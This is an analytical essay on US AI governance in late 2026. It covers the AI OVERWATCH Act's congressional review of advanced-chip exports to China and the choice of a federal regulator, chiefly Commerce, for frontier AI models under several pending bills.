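Congress may soon become another outside reviewer of export licences. Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), the administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela's Maduro government. Congress would then have 30 days to review the export and could block it through a joint resolution. Mast modelled this on Congress's review of foreign arms sales, which dates from 1976.

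The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in early 2026, with one member voting present. The bill by then also included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, opposed it and shared a post that said the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", adding "Correct", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s, but that he himself would advise against it.

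Senators of both parties sponsored a companion bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* Act. In July Senator Jim Banks had the measure added to the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced it and two other chip-control measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The administration still saw no need for new limits in late November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

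On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures in the final defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that the ban on Blackwell sales would now last at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law. It had not done so by 4 December, and congressional leaders had not released the final text, so it was uncertain whether the 30-day review would survive unchanged.

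### Congress as another political actor

The review would give Congress limited power to stop a sale, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature. A president who wanted the sale would presumably veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. If every member voted, the Democrats would still need about 30 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

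The requirement to notify Congress would probably matter more, because lawmakers would learn about a sale while they could still object publicly. The public did not learn how many H200s Commerce had approved until a House committee published the records in November 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Commerce greenlit over 800,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China*). An official who had overruled the Defense Department as a favour would have more reason to hesitate if the opposition party were about to read the file.

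But legislative review does not remove politics, because members of Congress have voters, donors and allies. An advocacy group sent Republicans on the committee a fact sheet in favour of the AI OVERWATCH Act, and two Republican members said that paid influencers were spreading claims against it. Nvidia would have an incentive to lobby Congress over every large licence. The November election will also change who controls the review in January, so the same sale could face a different response.

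Darrell Issa, the committee member who voted present, objected on practical grounds that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review to happen at the start of the process so that it would not delay production. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, saw delay as an advantage because it would hold up H200 sales that he could not persuade colleagues to ban. Both views are reasonable, but they show how a review period can be used to obstruct a policy even when nobody has found a problem with a particular buyer.

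A legislature would be better suited to reviewing the rules for approving workloads than to reviewing individual jobs. Lawmakers can debate in public whether a threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, but few can judge a training method, and showing it to hundreds of them would risk leaks. Each 30-day review would also delay a developer by a period in which the largest training runs grow by about 12%. Five legislatures reviewing a job one after another would take five months. If lawmakers reviewed only the rules, they might miss a corrupt approval, so they would still need the power to request individual files afterwards.

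### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Three bills before Congress would give the Commerce Department power over advanced AI models as well as chips. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each bill would create a regulator in the department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| Bill | Who tests models | Main power over developers |
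|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, which the Secretary can enforce by blocking a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block dangerous models |

The strongest argument for Commerce is speed, because the department already contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, and BIS, which has licensing experience. A new agency would have to recruit scarce specialists while the technology was changing quickly. In 2024 a Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence* Act, had already proposed an AI safety review office in the department. Commerce's responsibility for business can also help counter excessive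 caution. Officials in a security agency would take the blame for an accident but would lose little by refusing useful models, so they might refuse too many.

The main argument against Commerce is that the same secretary would regulate AI companies, promote American business and take part in trade negotiations. Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, while accusations that Commerce protected Nvidia's sales remain unresolved. Even if those accusations prove false, the department would struggle to persuade developers and other governments that trade had not influenced its decisions about models.

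Much would also depend on how Commerce divided the work. A commentary on LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the duties the bill would give one office: reviewing and changing the thresholds that determine which companies the act covers, licensing the private evaluators, collecting fees and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. If a separate technical board controlled the thresholds, it would be harder to change one to favour a company, though the board might respond more slowly to a new danger.

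Other bills would use different departments. One from July 2026 would let Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. An earlier one would have the Energy Department test models against attempts to defeat their safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department has long experience with nuclear secrets, but its laboratories also develop and use AI. Congress addressed a similar conflict of interest in the 1970s by abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and giving the regulatory work to a separate commission. Congress could separate the two roles for AI as well, but that would take time.

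Private evaluators could reduce Commerce's control. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing them because suitable tests do not exist yet and the government should not have to invent them alone. Under the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that the article describes, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an evaluator considered too dangerous, even if Commerce stayed silent. The act would also require GAO to report every year on whether evaluators remained independent of AI companies, according to another LessWrong commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*.

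Supporters of government testing worry more about industry influence. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and to require independent audits. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this position. Its sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also let states adopt stronger protections, so a state could act if Commerce became too lenient, although developers might face many different rules.

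Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. This is a problem because the Secretary could halt a model before the detailed standards were in force. Emergency powers make sense when a danger may arise before the rules take effect, but the act could require a second department to confirm each order within a few days until the standards are in force.

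The choice of regulator would matter abroad if the United States joined an international approval system, because one of its agencies would have to hold the American signing key. A Commerce secretary negotiating tariffs with another member might have to decide in the same week whether to approve that country's largest training run. Splitting the key between Commerce and Energy would make it harder to trade one decision for the other, but it would also let a second department delay every job.
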